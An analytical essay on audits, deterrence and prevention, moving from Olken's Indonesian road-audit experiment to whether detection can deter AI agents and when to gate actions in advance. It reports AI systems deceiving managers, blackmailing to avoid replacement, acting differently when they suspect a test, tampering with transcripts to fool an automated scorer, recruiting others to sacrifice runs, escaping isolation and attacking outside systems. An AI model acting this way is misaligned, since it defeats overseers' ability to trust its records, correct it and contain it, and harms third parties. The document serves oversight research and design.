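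Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, people learned before construction began that auditors would definitely come. The auditors would inspect the accounts and the road, then present their findings at an open village meeting. The other 325 villages kept the usual 4% chance.

To measure theft, Olken needed information that the village officials didn't control, much as the Danish tax authority had reports from employers and banks. After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Missing spending was the difference between the cost the officials reported and the cost estimated from this information. Since some sand and gravel always gets lost, Olken also had four short test roads built to measure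 the normal loss.

Missing spending on the main road items averaged 27.7% in villages with the usual audit risk and 19.2% in those certain to be audited, a reduction of 8.5 percentage points, or about 30%. If the audits had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When Olken included smaller structures such as culverts, the reduction was 9.1 points, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 3%. Under one method of analysis, the reduction was only 4.8 points for roads alone, which could easily be chance, but 9 points with the smaller structures included. The two averages are less certain than the difference between them, because they depend on the losses measured on the test roads.

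The threat of an audit seems to have caused the reduction. In each subdistrict with certain audits, auditors visited one village during construction, partly to show that the threat was real. They audited the other villages only after Olken's engineers had measured the work, so they could not have corrected anything there first. Olken found no significant difference between the two kinds of village.

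Officials who knew that auditors were coming still failed to account for almost a fifth of the money. Olken's main explanation is that being audited did not guarantee sanctions. The auditors found at least one problem in 90% of villages, but most were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily expenditure ledger properly, 38% had not followed the purchasing rules, and 17% lacked sufficient receipts. In one case, auditors could not verify the purchase of 300 sacks of cement because there was no receipt. Someone may have stolen the money or lost the receipt. The auditors had enough evidence to prosecute in very few cases, if any.

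Officials had more to fear from their neighbours, because a village head could lose his position if the auditors embarrassed him at the public meeting. Among heads who faced an election within two years, Olken estimates that audits that were certain to happen reduced missing spending to about 6%. This suggests such audits work much better when a real sanction follows, although Olken did not assign election dates at random, so these heads may have differed from the others in other ways.

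Some officials may also have switched to giving jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. On average, about 30% of households had someone working on the road for pay. The certainty of an audit raised the chance of such work by about 14 percentage points for relatives of the project's head and by about 8 points for relatives of village government officials. Officials who expected an audit may instead have wanted workers they could trust. Olken tested this explanation by checking whether work also increased for people with many social connections, whom officials should also have found easy to trust, and found no significant increase. He considers the evidence for favouritism suggestive but not conclusive.

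Official audits may also have made villagers less watchful. In a separate part of the experiment, Olken distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings about project spending in some villages, and added anonymous comment forms in others. On average, neither measure reduced missing spending much. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the experiment and found a large effect in villages that were not certain to be audited, but none in villages that were. They suggest that people monitor less when they can rely on a credible official audit.

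The audits cost about $335 each, and Olken estimates a net benefit of about $245 per village after counting villagers' time, the burden of taxes and the longer life of the road. He suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might have achieved most of the benefit for less money. The Brazilian experiment of 2009 is consistent with this, since corruption fell by about 20% after a much smaller increase in audit risk, though the two studies measured corruption differently.

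The Indonesian experiment covered a single round of projects, so it can't show whether the effect would last. Officials might learn to bribe the auditors or produce better receipts. In Puerto Rico, according to a study that Avis and colleagues cite, audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption only temporarily. In Java, the certainty of an audit prevented less than a third of the losses, even though the auditors were new and officials had had no time to adapt. Auditors reliably inspected the road and the accounts, but they often couldn't prove who had taken the money, and villagers had to impose most of the sanctions themselves.

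## Whether detection can deter an AI system

Suppose the company's invoice agent pays a supplier £4,000 without the manager's approval, and the log shows it. The log could in principle deter the employee who gave the agent the task, the company that runs the agent, the developer that trained its model, and the model itself.

Detection can deter the employee, the company and the developer in the ordinary way, because each can lose more from such a payment than it gains. The company can discipline the employee if the log shows that she told the agent to skip the approval. A regulator might fine the company for letting an agent make payments without a limit, and customers can leave a developer whose model ignores clear instructions. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the employee's message, the agent's settings and the instructions the model received, as well as the record of the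 payment.

Deterring users could prevent many violations, because agents often break rules in response to a user's message. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation and a small, unlikely fine for breaking it. When an employee said the order was urgent, no model followed the regulation in more than 9% of trials. An employee who knows her messages are logged may hesitate to invent a deadline. But deterring users can't help when no user asked for the violation, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

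### What a sanction would mean for a model

A developer can give a model a low reward, retrain it or shut it down. Reward is a score that the developer's software computes during training and uses to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A low reward makes the behaviour that led to it less likely. But the model doesn't receive reward as a worker receives wages, and a model in everyday use usually gets no reward.

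An instance, which is one running copy of a model, often stops when its task ends, before anyone reads the log. Most of the instances that attacked Hugging Face had stopped before OpenAI found out that its agents were responsible. Deactivating the main model afterwards could not make those instances worse off.

The prospect of a sanction could still influence an instance while it is running. People make wills because they care about what happens after they die, and a model's behaviour might similarly depend on what it expects to happen to later copies. Redwood Research raises the question of whether later outcomes matter to "reward-seekers", AIs that try to get the most reward at the end of an episode, such as a single task. Such an AI may not know or care about a reward computed long afterwards. An audit months after the task may fail to deter it for the same reason.

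Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that training could favour equally. A fitness-seeker tries to keep its influence over how the AI behaves once deployed, or pursues something closely tied to that influence, such as reward. A schemer wants the influence as a means to something else. A "kludge" is a mixture of other motives that happens to produce the behaviour training favours. Detection can lead to retraining, which threatens the influence that fitness-seekers and schemers want, so either might behave well to avoid being caught, or might hide its violations. A kludge might follow a rule out of something like habit, in which case the threat of retraining would not make it more likely to comply. Since all three can do equally well in training, a developer can't tell from good results which kind it has, or whether a threat would work.

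### Training on detected failures

If a reviewer finds that an AI system made a payment without approval, the developer can use the case in training to penalise similar behaviour. The next version of the model should then be less likely to skip an approval. Training can correct the cause of the error in this way even if no instance of the model ever expects a penalty, whereas deterrence works only if an instance expects one.

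Researchers often describe both in the same economic language. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's model of crime to training. They define a model as having an "incentive" to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

In their model, a solver answers questions and an auditor decides which answers to check. Ordinary training gives the solver some extra reward, Ω, for persuasive wrong answers. The solver receives r₁ for a good answer or one that nobody checks, and a lower reward, r₂, when an audit finds a bad one. If the auditor checks a share *p* of the answers, training pushes the solver towards good answers when

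p × (r₁ − r₂) > Ω

With a difference of 5 between the rewards and an Ω of 1, the auditor has to check more than 20% of the answers. This resembles the condition for deterring an employee, but the auditor is also learning. Suppose it earns 10 for catching a bad answer, pays 1 for each audit, and loses another 2 for each false alarm. As the solver improves, audits become less worthwhile. The auditor gains nothing from further checks once the share of good answers reaches

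(10 − 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%

The solver's penalty does not appear in this calculation. Raising the difference between its rewards from 5 to 10 lowers the audit rate at the balance point from 20% to 10%, but the share of good answers stays at 75%. The inspection game described earlier works the same way, since heavier penalties reduce the inspector's reason to inspect.

Agarwal and colleagues also show that training does not settle at this balance on its own, so they keep adjusting the rewards as the solver and auditor learn. In their programming tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations (plausible but incorrect answers) by up to 52% compared with their best baselines.

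Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested whether frequent or severe audits work better in training. An imperfect scoring program rated a small model's answers, and the model learned to earn high scores without improving much. In an audit, a more reliable scorer replaced the first score and imposed a penalty if the first score had been far too high. The researchers varied how often audits happened but kept the average penalty the same. AI judges then compared the model's answers from before and after this training.

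| Audit probability | Size of the fine (multiplier) | How often judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 70.8% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones, as they seem to with people, but probably for a different reason. A rare, very large penalty gives a few answers so much weight in a training update that the others have little effect. This can happen even if the model has no information about the audit rate.

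Some of the improvement also came from the better scores rather than the fines. When Wang and colleagues audited 5% of answers without fining any, judges preferred the trained model 68.0% of the time, which suggests that the better scores accounted for about a third of the gain at that audit rate. They did not run this comparison at 20%, where more of the training would have used the better scores. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger models.

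Training on detected failures can also teach a model to avoid detection. In another version of the experiment, the researchers audited an answer whenever two scoring programs disagreed about it by more than a fixed amount. They found 3.7% more answers just below this threshold than expected, compared with 0.1% when audits were random. The evidence is weak, because the margin of error for the difference just includes zero. But if the effect held up in larger models, it would be a serious problem, because it could arise without the model planning to evade an audit.

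### When retraining can keep up

In *low stakes alignment*, a 2021 post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a setting where detection and retraining could be enough without deterrence. A situation is low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The model may behave badly when circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before the errors add up to much.

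Christiano uses ρ for the largest possible loss from one decision and *k* for the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The damage before retraining can therefore reach about ρ × *k*, which has to be small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose an agent sorts 1,000 customer emails a day, the worst mistake costs £2, and the developer needs ten days to find errors and retrain the model. The developer can lose at most £2 × 10,000 = £20,000 in that time. If the agent can also make payments of £50,000, a single mistake can cost more than £20,000.

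Christiano wants the system's total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, to grow no faster than ρ × k × √T, where *T* is the number of decisions. If the system makes a hundred times as many decisions, the limit on total loss becomes only ten times as large, so the limit on average loss per decision falls to a tenth. He concedes that mathematicians have proved such a guarantee only for simpler learning problems than training neural networks. He expects something similar to hold for neural networks, but says he would change his mind if experiments suggested otherwise.

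Slow detection makes *k* larger. After the Medicare breach, retraining could not have begun until OpenAI noticed the intrusion, up to 54 days later. The July agents went from getting their first private data to running their own commands on Hugging Face's systems in less than a day.

The low-stakes setting also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take control from people. An agent that falsifies its record threatens this condition, because the developer may then train on false examples. Reviewers must also be able to recognise bad decisions. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people cannot understand, each harmless on its own. He introduced the low-stakes setting to isolate part of the alignment problem, and he does not claim that all uses of AI fit it.

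### Telling a model that it might be caught

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published an early experiment on the risk of detection in 2023. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, act as a stock trader under pressure to improve its results, and gave it an illegal insider tip. It often traded on the tip and then hid the reason from its manager. It made fewer such trades when the prompt described a higher risk of getting caught, but it did not stop completely. The drop looks like deterrence, but the model might instead have become more obedient without weighing any consequences, because a prompt that emphasises detection also reminds it that the trade is forbidden.

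Okamoto and colleagues tested models from 2025 and 2026 in a new scenario, so their study does not replicate the trading experiment. The purchasing assistant had to choose among five suppliers of printer toner. The cheapest charged $2,800, and the cheapest with the required environmental certificate charged $2,400 more. Some prompts did not mention enforcement. Others described an unlikely audit with a $2,400 fine, a possible audit with a $4,800 fine, or a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. The researchers ran each request 25 times.

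If the models were simply weighing costs, a small fine should never make compliance less likely than no fine. It did for half of them when the prompt stated the regulation as a fact rather than a command:

| Model | Compliance with no fine mentioned | Compliance with a small, unlikely fine |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 60% | 8% |
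| Gemini 3 Flash | 40% | 10% |

Even when the prompt said that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, Gemini's compliance fell from 100% to 34% with the small fine and returned to 100% with the large one. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for arriving late. The models may likewise have taken the small fine as a reason to compare costs instead of following the rule.

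When the fine was small, mentioning in the prompt that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. This news didn't change the stated size of the fine or chance of an audit. It may have made the threat more credible, or it may have reminded the models that companies should follow the rule. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

It also can't show that a sanction on the model itself would deter it, because the company would have paid the fine. A model that broke the rule when the fine was small and followed it when the fine was large was acting as an employee might when weighing the company's costs. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash followed the rule when it was worded as a command, both with no fine and with a small one, which looks more like obedience than deterrence.

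A single result from 25 trials has a 95% confidence interval about 20 percentage points wide, but the largest changes are too big for chance to explain easily. The study covers one kind of purchase, and most of the models are open ones that companies can run themselves, not the most capable available. The results are somewhat encouraging for reviewers, because in 96% of 6,743 violations the model's stated reasons mentioned the rule it was breaking. In the other 4%, the reasons mentioned only things like price or delivery. Two of the more compliant models, Mistral Small and Qwen, had the highest rates of these silent violations.

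Another experiment, in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), tested whether models can work out how an audit rule affects them. The models chose how to report the factors behind an answer. Under one audit rule, the chance of a check depended on what the model reported, so hiding a factor could raise the model's expected payoff, while under the other rule hiding one did not. When the researchers listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the models almost always hid factors under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When the researchers gave only the audit rule, far fewer chose the truthful report.

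The models may therefore have been picking the largest number in a table rather than anticipating an audit. The experiment still has a practical lesson for auditors, which is that agents have an incentive to conceal information if reporting less lowers their chance of being checked. Checking at least 10% of reports regardless of their content made telling the truth the best choice in 98.4% of 600 simulated cases.

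### Tests that a model may recognise

In one of Anthropic's 2025 "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 made this threat much more often when it wrote that it believed the situation was real than when it wrote that the situation was probably a test.

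A model that behaves well when it expects researchers to read everything in a test might be avoiding detection, or it might have learned what a good answer to a safety test looks like. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning beliefs at random, so some other difference between the runs could have affected both the belief and the behaviour. The result shows at least that good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

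In 2025, Francesca Gomez used the same kind of scenario to test measures that organisations use against dishonest or disgruntled staff. One measure let the agent report its concern to an outside body that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, and blackmail fell sharply. This result is useful for anyone deploying an agent, but it is weak evidence about deterrence, because the agent had less to gain from blackmail once it had a legitimate way to pause its replacement.

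Tests could discipline an AI system that cannot recognise them, even without punishment. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* presents a theoretical model of an agent that may prefer a different action from the one its owner prefers, and that cannot tell whether it is being tested. This uncertainty can lead a misaligned agent to reveal its misalignment sometimes and behave well at other times.

In a simplified example, an agent wants to misbehave in one real task, but its owner will give it that task only if it passes a test. If the agent can recognise the test, it can behave well there and misbehave in the real task every time. If the test and the task look identical and it remembers neither, it has to use the same probability of misbehaving, *q*, in both. Its chance of passing the test and then misbehaving in the real task is (1 − q) × q, which peaks at 25% when it misbehaves half the time.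 If it must pass nine tests, its chance of success peaks at 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 4%, when it misbehaves 10% of the time.

This works only if the agent cares about getting the real task and cannot tell it from a test. The blackmail experiment suggests that agents can often tell the two apart. Even in the example, the agent misbehaves in some real tasks, so the owner would need many convincing tests for any task where one failure would be serious.

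### The review that never took place

The agents in the July 2026 incident believed that something would check how they had got their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had a general way to get the correct answer to any task in the test without solving it. They could have submitted these answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained in a forbidden way, although OpenAI had not implemented this check.

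The belief seems to have discouraged the simple cheat. The agents spent days looking for something more convincing, and warned newcomers not to look at the answers in case doing so appeared in their transcripts. This is probably the best evidence so far that an expected review can affect what AI agents do outside an experiment about deterrence. But there was no comparison group that expected no review. Many agents also stopped before submitting anything, and the investigators did not closely examine which cheats the others finally used.

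The agents then put much of their effort into defeating the review. At least 20% of those in the investigators' set showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and a looser search raised the estimate to around half. One agent was a main coordinator, and more than 15% of the work it assigned concerned such tampering. In the reasoning the investigators read, the agents always aimed to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, but the falsified entries ended up in transcripts that people later relied on.

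Agents that had seen a forbidden answer expected to be disqualified whatever they did next. Someone who already faces the full penalty for a small offence has no reason to avoid a larger one, a problem economists call marginal deterrence. Other agents used this argument to recruit volunteers for experiments that could end the volunteer's run or ruin its chance of completing its task. They told one candidate that it had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. They also looked for agents with little computing budget left.

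Some agents accepted, and several crashed or ended their own runs while giving the group useful information. Threatening an agent's score is a weak deterrent if the agent will give up that score to help others. These agents may not have been acting out of altruism, though. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, so the volunteers may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Either way, their behaviour did not depend only on what would happen to their own task.

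### Whether to rely on deterring models

The best argument for trying to deter models is that expecting a check can change their behaviour with almost no effort from the developer. The July agents kept looking for another route for days because they believed in a review that didn't exist. Larger fines and news of enforcement led several of Okamoto's models to follow the rule again. A developer that runs thousands of instances can't examine each one, so even a partial effect would be useful. Whether a model fears anything matters little, as long as it reliably behaves better when it expects a review.

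But the experiments do not show that the prospect of detection reliably deters AI systems. The same small fine left one model's compliance at 100% and reduced another's to 34%, so a developer who announces a fine could reduce compliance. Agents may also discover that no review takes place. The July agents had already found ways to send information about the scoring back to the board after submitting, so one agent that cheated successfully could have told all the others that nobody was checking. And an agent that expects a review has a reason to falsify its own record if it can reach it.

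For now, the case against relying on deterrence is stronger than the case for it. A developer that warns its agents about reviews should first make sure they can't alter the evidence, and should not assume the warning will prevent any particular violation. A useful experiment would randomly assign agents to two groups, give both the same tasks, tell only one group that a reviewer will read its transcripts, and keep a separate record that neither group can change. Researchers could then count attempts to tamper with the transcripts as well as attempts to cheat, since a warning that reduced cheating but increased tampering could leave the developer worse off.

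## Where prevention is stronger

Suppose an AI agent at a biology laboratory posts instructions on a public website for making a dangerous virus. The laboratory has a perfect audit trail, and within a second an alert shows the right person what the agent published and where. She takes the page down ten seconds later, but 40 strangers' computers have already copied it.

Detection was certain and almost immediate, but the disclosure could not be reversed once the first copy was made. The laboratory can still warn health authorities, prevent copies beyond the 40 already made, and change the agent's permissions. Neither these steps nor a sanction can make the instructions secret again, and the prospect of a sanction evidently didn't stop the agent. A biologist who had to read each post before it went out could have kept the instructions secret, even if the laboratory kept no log.

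The laboratory could try to trace the copies and punish anyone who uses them. Publishers have tried to track digital works with watermarks (hidden marks in a file), but Feigenbaum and colleagues note that people have often circumvented them. An AI developer that publishes its model's weights can't recall the copies either, and anyone who has one can try to train the safeguards out of it.

### Fast, numerous and indifferent

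Even reversible harm may build up faster than anyone reviews it. If an invoice agent makes 20 wrong payments a minute and a clerk responds to the alert after half an hour, the agent will have made 600 wrong payments, worth £240,000 at £400 each. A limit of £5,000 an hour would have stopped it after 12 payments, within the first minute.

Deterrence also weakens when many people break a rule at once. An employee who gains 100 from a violation, keeps the gain and faces a sanction of 500 comes out ahead on average if the chance of a sanction is below 20%. Suppose her employer detects every violation but has time to discipline only ten people a month. The chance of a sanction is then 50% if 20 people break the rule that month, but only 10% if 100 do. It falls below 20% once more than 50 people break the rule, and each additional violator lowers it further for everyone.

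The same limit applies to correction. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistake, so a new invoice format could cause a thousand wrong payments in one morning. If each takes an hour to correct and the staff have 300 hours before the suppliers spend the money, 700 errors remain. An automatic check with the right rule stops the thousandth wrong payment as easily as the first, although a flaw in the check would let all thousand through.

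Sanctions don't deter actors who have nothing to lose, live beyond the reach of any court, or don't care about being punished. The sanction on an employee may be capped below her gain, as in the earlier example, and a running copy of a model may have stopped before anyone reads its log. An audit trail can still help people repair what such actors did, but it gives little protection when the harm is permanent.

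### Shavell's comparison

Economists have for decades compared liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, with safety regulation, which tells people beforehand what precautions to take. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether the victim will sue, and what each system costs to run. These factors also apply to audit trails, because liability is an after-the-fact safeguard with a court as the reviewer.

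**Knowledge of the risk** favours liability when the people taking the risk understand it better than the authority does. A company knows which of its suppliers are reliable and how much a late payment costs, so it can choose its own precautions for an invoice agent. It knows much less about the model inside the agent. The developer knows the model but not the suppliers, and it can be wrong even about the model, as OpenAI was about what its agents would do in July. A public body such as AISI, which tests models from several developers, may know more about a dangerous capability than any one company that uses them. This supports leaving everyday decisions to the deployer, but it is a weaker reason to leave decisions about rare and severe risks to the developer alone.

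Liability is too weak a deterrent when a company can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a company with £1 million in assets runs an agent that could cause £100 million of harm. A safety measure costing £50,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.1%, preventing an average of £900,000 of harm a year. But the company can't lose more than its £1 million, so the measure is worth only £9,000 a year to it, and it has no financial reason to buy it. A perfect log wouldn't change this, because the company already assumes that a court will hold it liable.

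A large AI developer can pay for a lot of damage, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Governments can reduce this problem by requiring companies to show, before they operate, that they have enough money or insurance. This requirement is itself a preventive check. Audit trails can also help with prevention, because an insurer that can read a company's logs can charge it less if it is careful, which gives the company a reason to take care before anything goes wrong.

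**Escape from suit** also weakens liability. A victim may not know that anyone harmed her, or may be unable to show who did. Services Australia might not have discovered the breach of its Medicare portal without OpenAI's email, and a rejected job applicant rarely sees how a hiring system scored her. If only a quarter of victims sue, those responsible expect to pay for only a quarter of the harm they cause. Good audit trails improve this factor most, because they can connect a harm to the system that caused it. But they help only if someone outside the company can see them, because a company has little reason to search its own logs for people who might sue it.

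**Administrative cost** usually favours liability, because courts act only when someone has suffered harm. Shavell (2012) compared regulation with the negligence rule, under which a party that causes harm pays only if it took too little care. Suppose 1,000 companies use agents and ten of them cause harm in a year. Inspecting all 1,000 at £1,000 each costs £1 million, while investigating only the ten costs £200,000, even at £20,000 each. Shavell suggests that this advantage is also a reason for courts to examine behaviour in more detail than inspectors do, and observes that they do. But older American estimates put the cost of running the liability system at a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

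An organisation that reads its logs only after a complaint saves money in the same way, but it misses every violation that has not yet caused noticeable harm, including early signs of something worse.

Shavell concluded that societies were broadly sensible to control ordinary accidents mainly through liability and to restrict serious hazards to health and the environment directly. By the same reasoning, liability and a log suit an invoice agent with modest spending power, while a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs checks in advance. His list does not include whether harm can be undone. A rich company that is certain to be sued may take the right amount of care, but if an accident still kills someone, compensation can't reverse the death.

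### What each action costs

A small calculation shows how much depends on reversibility. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of its actions, and each violation does harm of 10,000. The average harm per action is then 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Recording an action costs 0.1. A gate, meaning a check that every action must pass before it happens, costs 2 and at first makes no mistakes. If the organisation recovers a share *r* of the harm, recording costs

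0.1 + 10 × (1 − r)

| Share of harm recovered | Cost per action with recording | Cost per action with a perfect gate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2 |
| 81% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 2 |
| None | 10.1 | 2 |

Recording costs less than the gate if the organisation recovers more than 81% of the harm. If it recovers nothing, recording costs slightly more than having no safeguard (10), unless the log deters someone or helps prevent the next violation.

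The share of harm recovered also depends on finding violations in time. If 95% of the harm is recoverable but reviewers find only half the violations while they can still be reversed, the organisation recovers 47.5% of the harm and pays 5.35 per action. A company that replaces a gate with a log because it considers its errors reversible can therefore lose money if it reviews the log too slowly.

Deterrence provides only limited help. In the Indonesian villages Olken studied, making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about 30%. If recording reduced violations by the same share and no harm were recoverable, the total loss would still be 7.1. Recording would have to deter 81% of violations to match the gate.

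The figures in the table are all averages, so they understate the value of the gate when one violation could destroy the organisation or kill many people. An organisation that can survive a thousand losses of 10,000 may not survive a single loss of 10 million, though the totals are equal.

### When the gate makes mistakes

Real gates block some harmless work. Aegis, Nian and colleagues' program for checking an agent's tool calls, wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless calls in their test. If each wrongly blocked action costs 50 in lost time, these errors add about 0.6 to the average cost of an action.

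A gate also lets some violations through. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in its test set, but a gate that misses 6% of attacks would have about a 5% chance of stopping all 48. An attacker who studies the gate may get past it more often than the attacks on a fixed list. If the gate misses 5% of violations and nobody can undo the harm, that adds another 0.5. The gate's total is then 2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.1, and recording has the lower total once the organisation recovers more than 70% of the harm.

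Blocking access can itself do permanent harm. If the doctor from the first section can't open an unconscious patient's file, the patient may die of a drug reaction that she could have avoided by reading it. If one wrong block in a thousand led to a death, no plausible gain in privacy would justify the blocking. Break-glass access remains sensible, even though nobody can make a curious doctor forget what she has read, because a needless death is worse than a permanent loss of privacy.

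Another weakness of human approval is that people who approve nearly every request may stop reading them. If a manager reads one request in five carefully, catches every violation among those, and approves the rest unread, her gate costs 2 per action and lets through 80% of the harm, which is 8. The total is 10, the same as with no safeguard. The log will also record her approval of each violation she missed, which may protect the agent's developer from blame without reducing the harm to victims.

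Prevention also failed in most of the 2026 incidents that earlier sections describe. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents from the internet and from one another, but the isolation failed. These failures are good evidence against trusting prevention alone, but much weaker evidence for relying on review instead, because the organisations found many of the violations late.

### The costs of recording everything

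A recording cost of 0.1 covers storage and processing but not the loss of privacy for the people in a comprehensive log. A hospital log that shows a nurse opening her own file at a sexual health clinic reveals that she has been a patient there, even though it contains no diagnosis. An AI agent's log may include customers' letters, passwords and the questions employees ask when they think they have made a mistake.

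People also change their behaviour when they know someone may read the record. Some of this is the purpose of deterrence, but monitoring can also discourage actions that break no rule. An employee might stop asking an AI assistant how to report her manager's fraud, or a doctor might not open a file she needs because she doesn't want to justify it later. These losses are hard to measure because they leave no entry in the log, so an organisation that counts only violations will tend to overestimate how well its monitoring works.

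A log is also worth stealing because it gathers scattered information in one place. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of copying it, and a theft does harm of 20 per entry. Each year of storage then adds 0.2 to the expected cost of an entry, so keeping entries for six months adds 0.1 and keeping them for ten years adds 2. If 95% of the harm from violations is recovered, recording would cost 0.7 per action with six months of storage and 2.6 with ten years, which is more than the perfect gate costs.

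One reply is to restrict who can read the log. A hospital can replace names with numbers and have a separate office keep the list linking them, so that an auditor learns a nurse's identity only after finding something suspicious. It can also require two people to open sensitive entries, and can record each opening. These measures protect staff from a nosy manager, but they only partly answer the worry about changed behaviour, because employees have to believe that the restrictions work. A court order or a later policy change could also open the records to people the hospital never intended to see them.

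Another reply is to delete entries early, which limits what a thief can take but also what an investigator can find. OpenAI's security staff documented the Medicare breach within 54 days. If the company had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it might never have found the breach. A sensible rule would keep records of ordinary actions briefly and records of serious ones longer, provided the organisation can tell them apart when it decides what to delete.

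Nian and colleagues answer the privacy objection by proposing that organisations keep better records rather than drop safeguards. An organisation could record only the fields its rules require, black out personal details, encrypt the entries, or store hashes in place of the text. Nian and colleagues concede they have not shown which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

Even a well-designed log doesn't settle what counts as misuse. Feigenbaum and colleagues cite Sloan and Warner, who list obstacles that remain once accountability tools are in place: people don't agree on norms for online privacy, computers handle context poorly, and organisations have too little legal and social incentive to maintain such systems.

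Gates raise privacy problems too, since software that checks an email before it leaves has to read it. But a gate can discard the text after the check, while an audit trail has to keep enough of it for someone else to judge later. A gate that keeps only a short record may therefore intrude less than a detailed log when the data are very sensitive and software can apply the rule.

### Gating what nobody can undo

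An organisation doesn't have to choose one method for everything. It can gate the few actions that nobody can undo and record the rest. Suppose that out of 1,000 actions, 20 do permanent harm when they break a rule, and the organisation can recover 95% of the harm from the other 980. With the earlier figures and a perfect gate, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Cost of 980 reversible actions | Cost of 20 irreversible actions | Total |
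|---|---|---|---|
| Record everything | 588 | 202 | 790 |
| Gate everything | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Record everything and gate the 20 | 588 | 42 | 630 |

The mixed design still does best with the imperfect gate, at 652. It also does best, at 710, if the organisation overlooks half of the irreversible actions and only records them. But mistakenly sending about 107 harmless, reversible actions through the gate would use up the whole saving.

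Fewer requests also make human approval more reliable. A manager who gets 200 requests a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes, and she will probably start to skim. If only four of the 200 are irreversible and she reviews only those, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes.

The company might let the invoice agent read invoices and draft payments without approval, and only log these actions. It could hold payments to known suppliers for an hour, so that a clerk has time to cancel a mistake. The agent would need the manager's approval to pay a new supplier or send customer data outside the company, and it would have no permission to delete backups. The one-hour delay is a useful compromise between requiring approval and only logging, because it keeps a payment reversible long enough for someone to review it.

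It is hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Steps that are harmless individually may together do permanent damage, as when an agent collects customers' details one at a time and then uploads the list. A single command may also run a script that does many things the gate doesn't check. It is therefore safer to place the gate where information or money leaves the organisation than to list every dangerous command. An agent that can't reach the internet can't publish a virus recipe there, whatever steps it takes first. Such boundaries still need testing, since OpenAI's agents got past one.

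Lampson's proposal for coarse access control fits this approach. If the firm in Geer's example sorts its employees into five groups and its files into four classes, it makes only 20 decisions instead of ten million. It could let everyone read ordinary files, rely on auditors to catch misuse of them, and strictly control access to the class that contains secrets. This simple rule is less precise, so some employees can open files they don't need. But people can understand it, and they have less reason to loosen it when it gets in their way.

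Nian and colleagues reply to people who think blocking matters more than auditing. They agree that blocking matters a great deal, but argue that an organisation still needs to explain why it blocked an action, trace what it allowed, and know who overrode a block. A gate can also record each decision as it makes it, which is the best time because an investigator can't later add details that nobody captured. They also recommend inspecting the software before deployment. A scan of an agent's code could show, for example, that its email tool has no step for a person to approve a message.

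Their reply shows that gates need records, but not that records are equally valuable everywhere. At the biology laboratory, a record of a blocked post would help staff find out why the agent tried to publish the instructions, while a record of an allowed post would mostly help them explain how the instructions became public. The laboratory will have to accept a slow gate, because an expert may need an hour to decide whether a scientific text is dangerous.

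### OpenAI returns to prior checks

OpenAI moved towards checking beforehand in the months after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes how the company assesses and reduces the most serious risks. The process covers externally deployed models and, in some cases, models used internally, because they might get around human oversight. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and most ran on an internal research model, so a process that concentrates on released models would have come too late for them.

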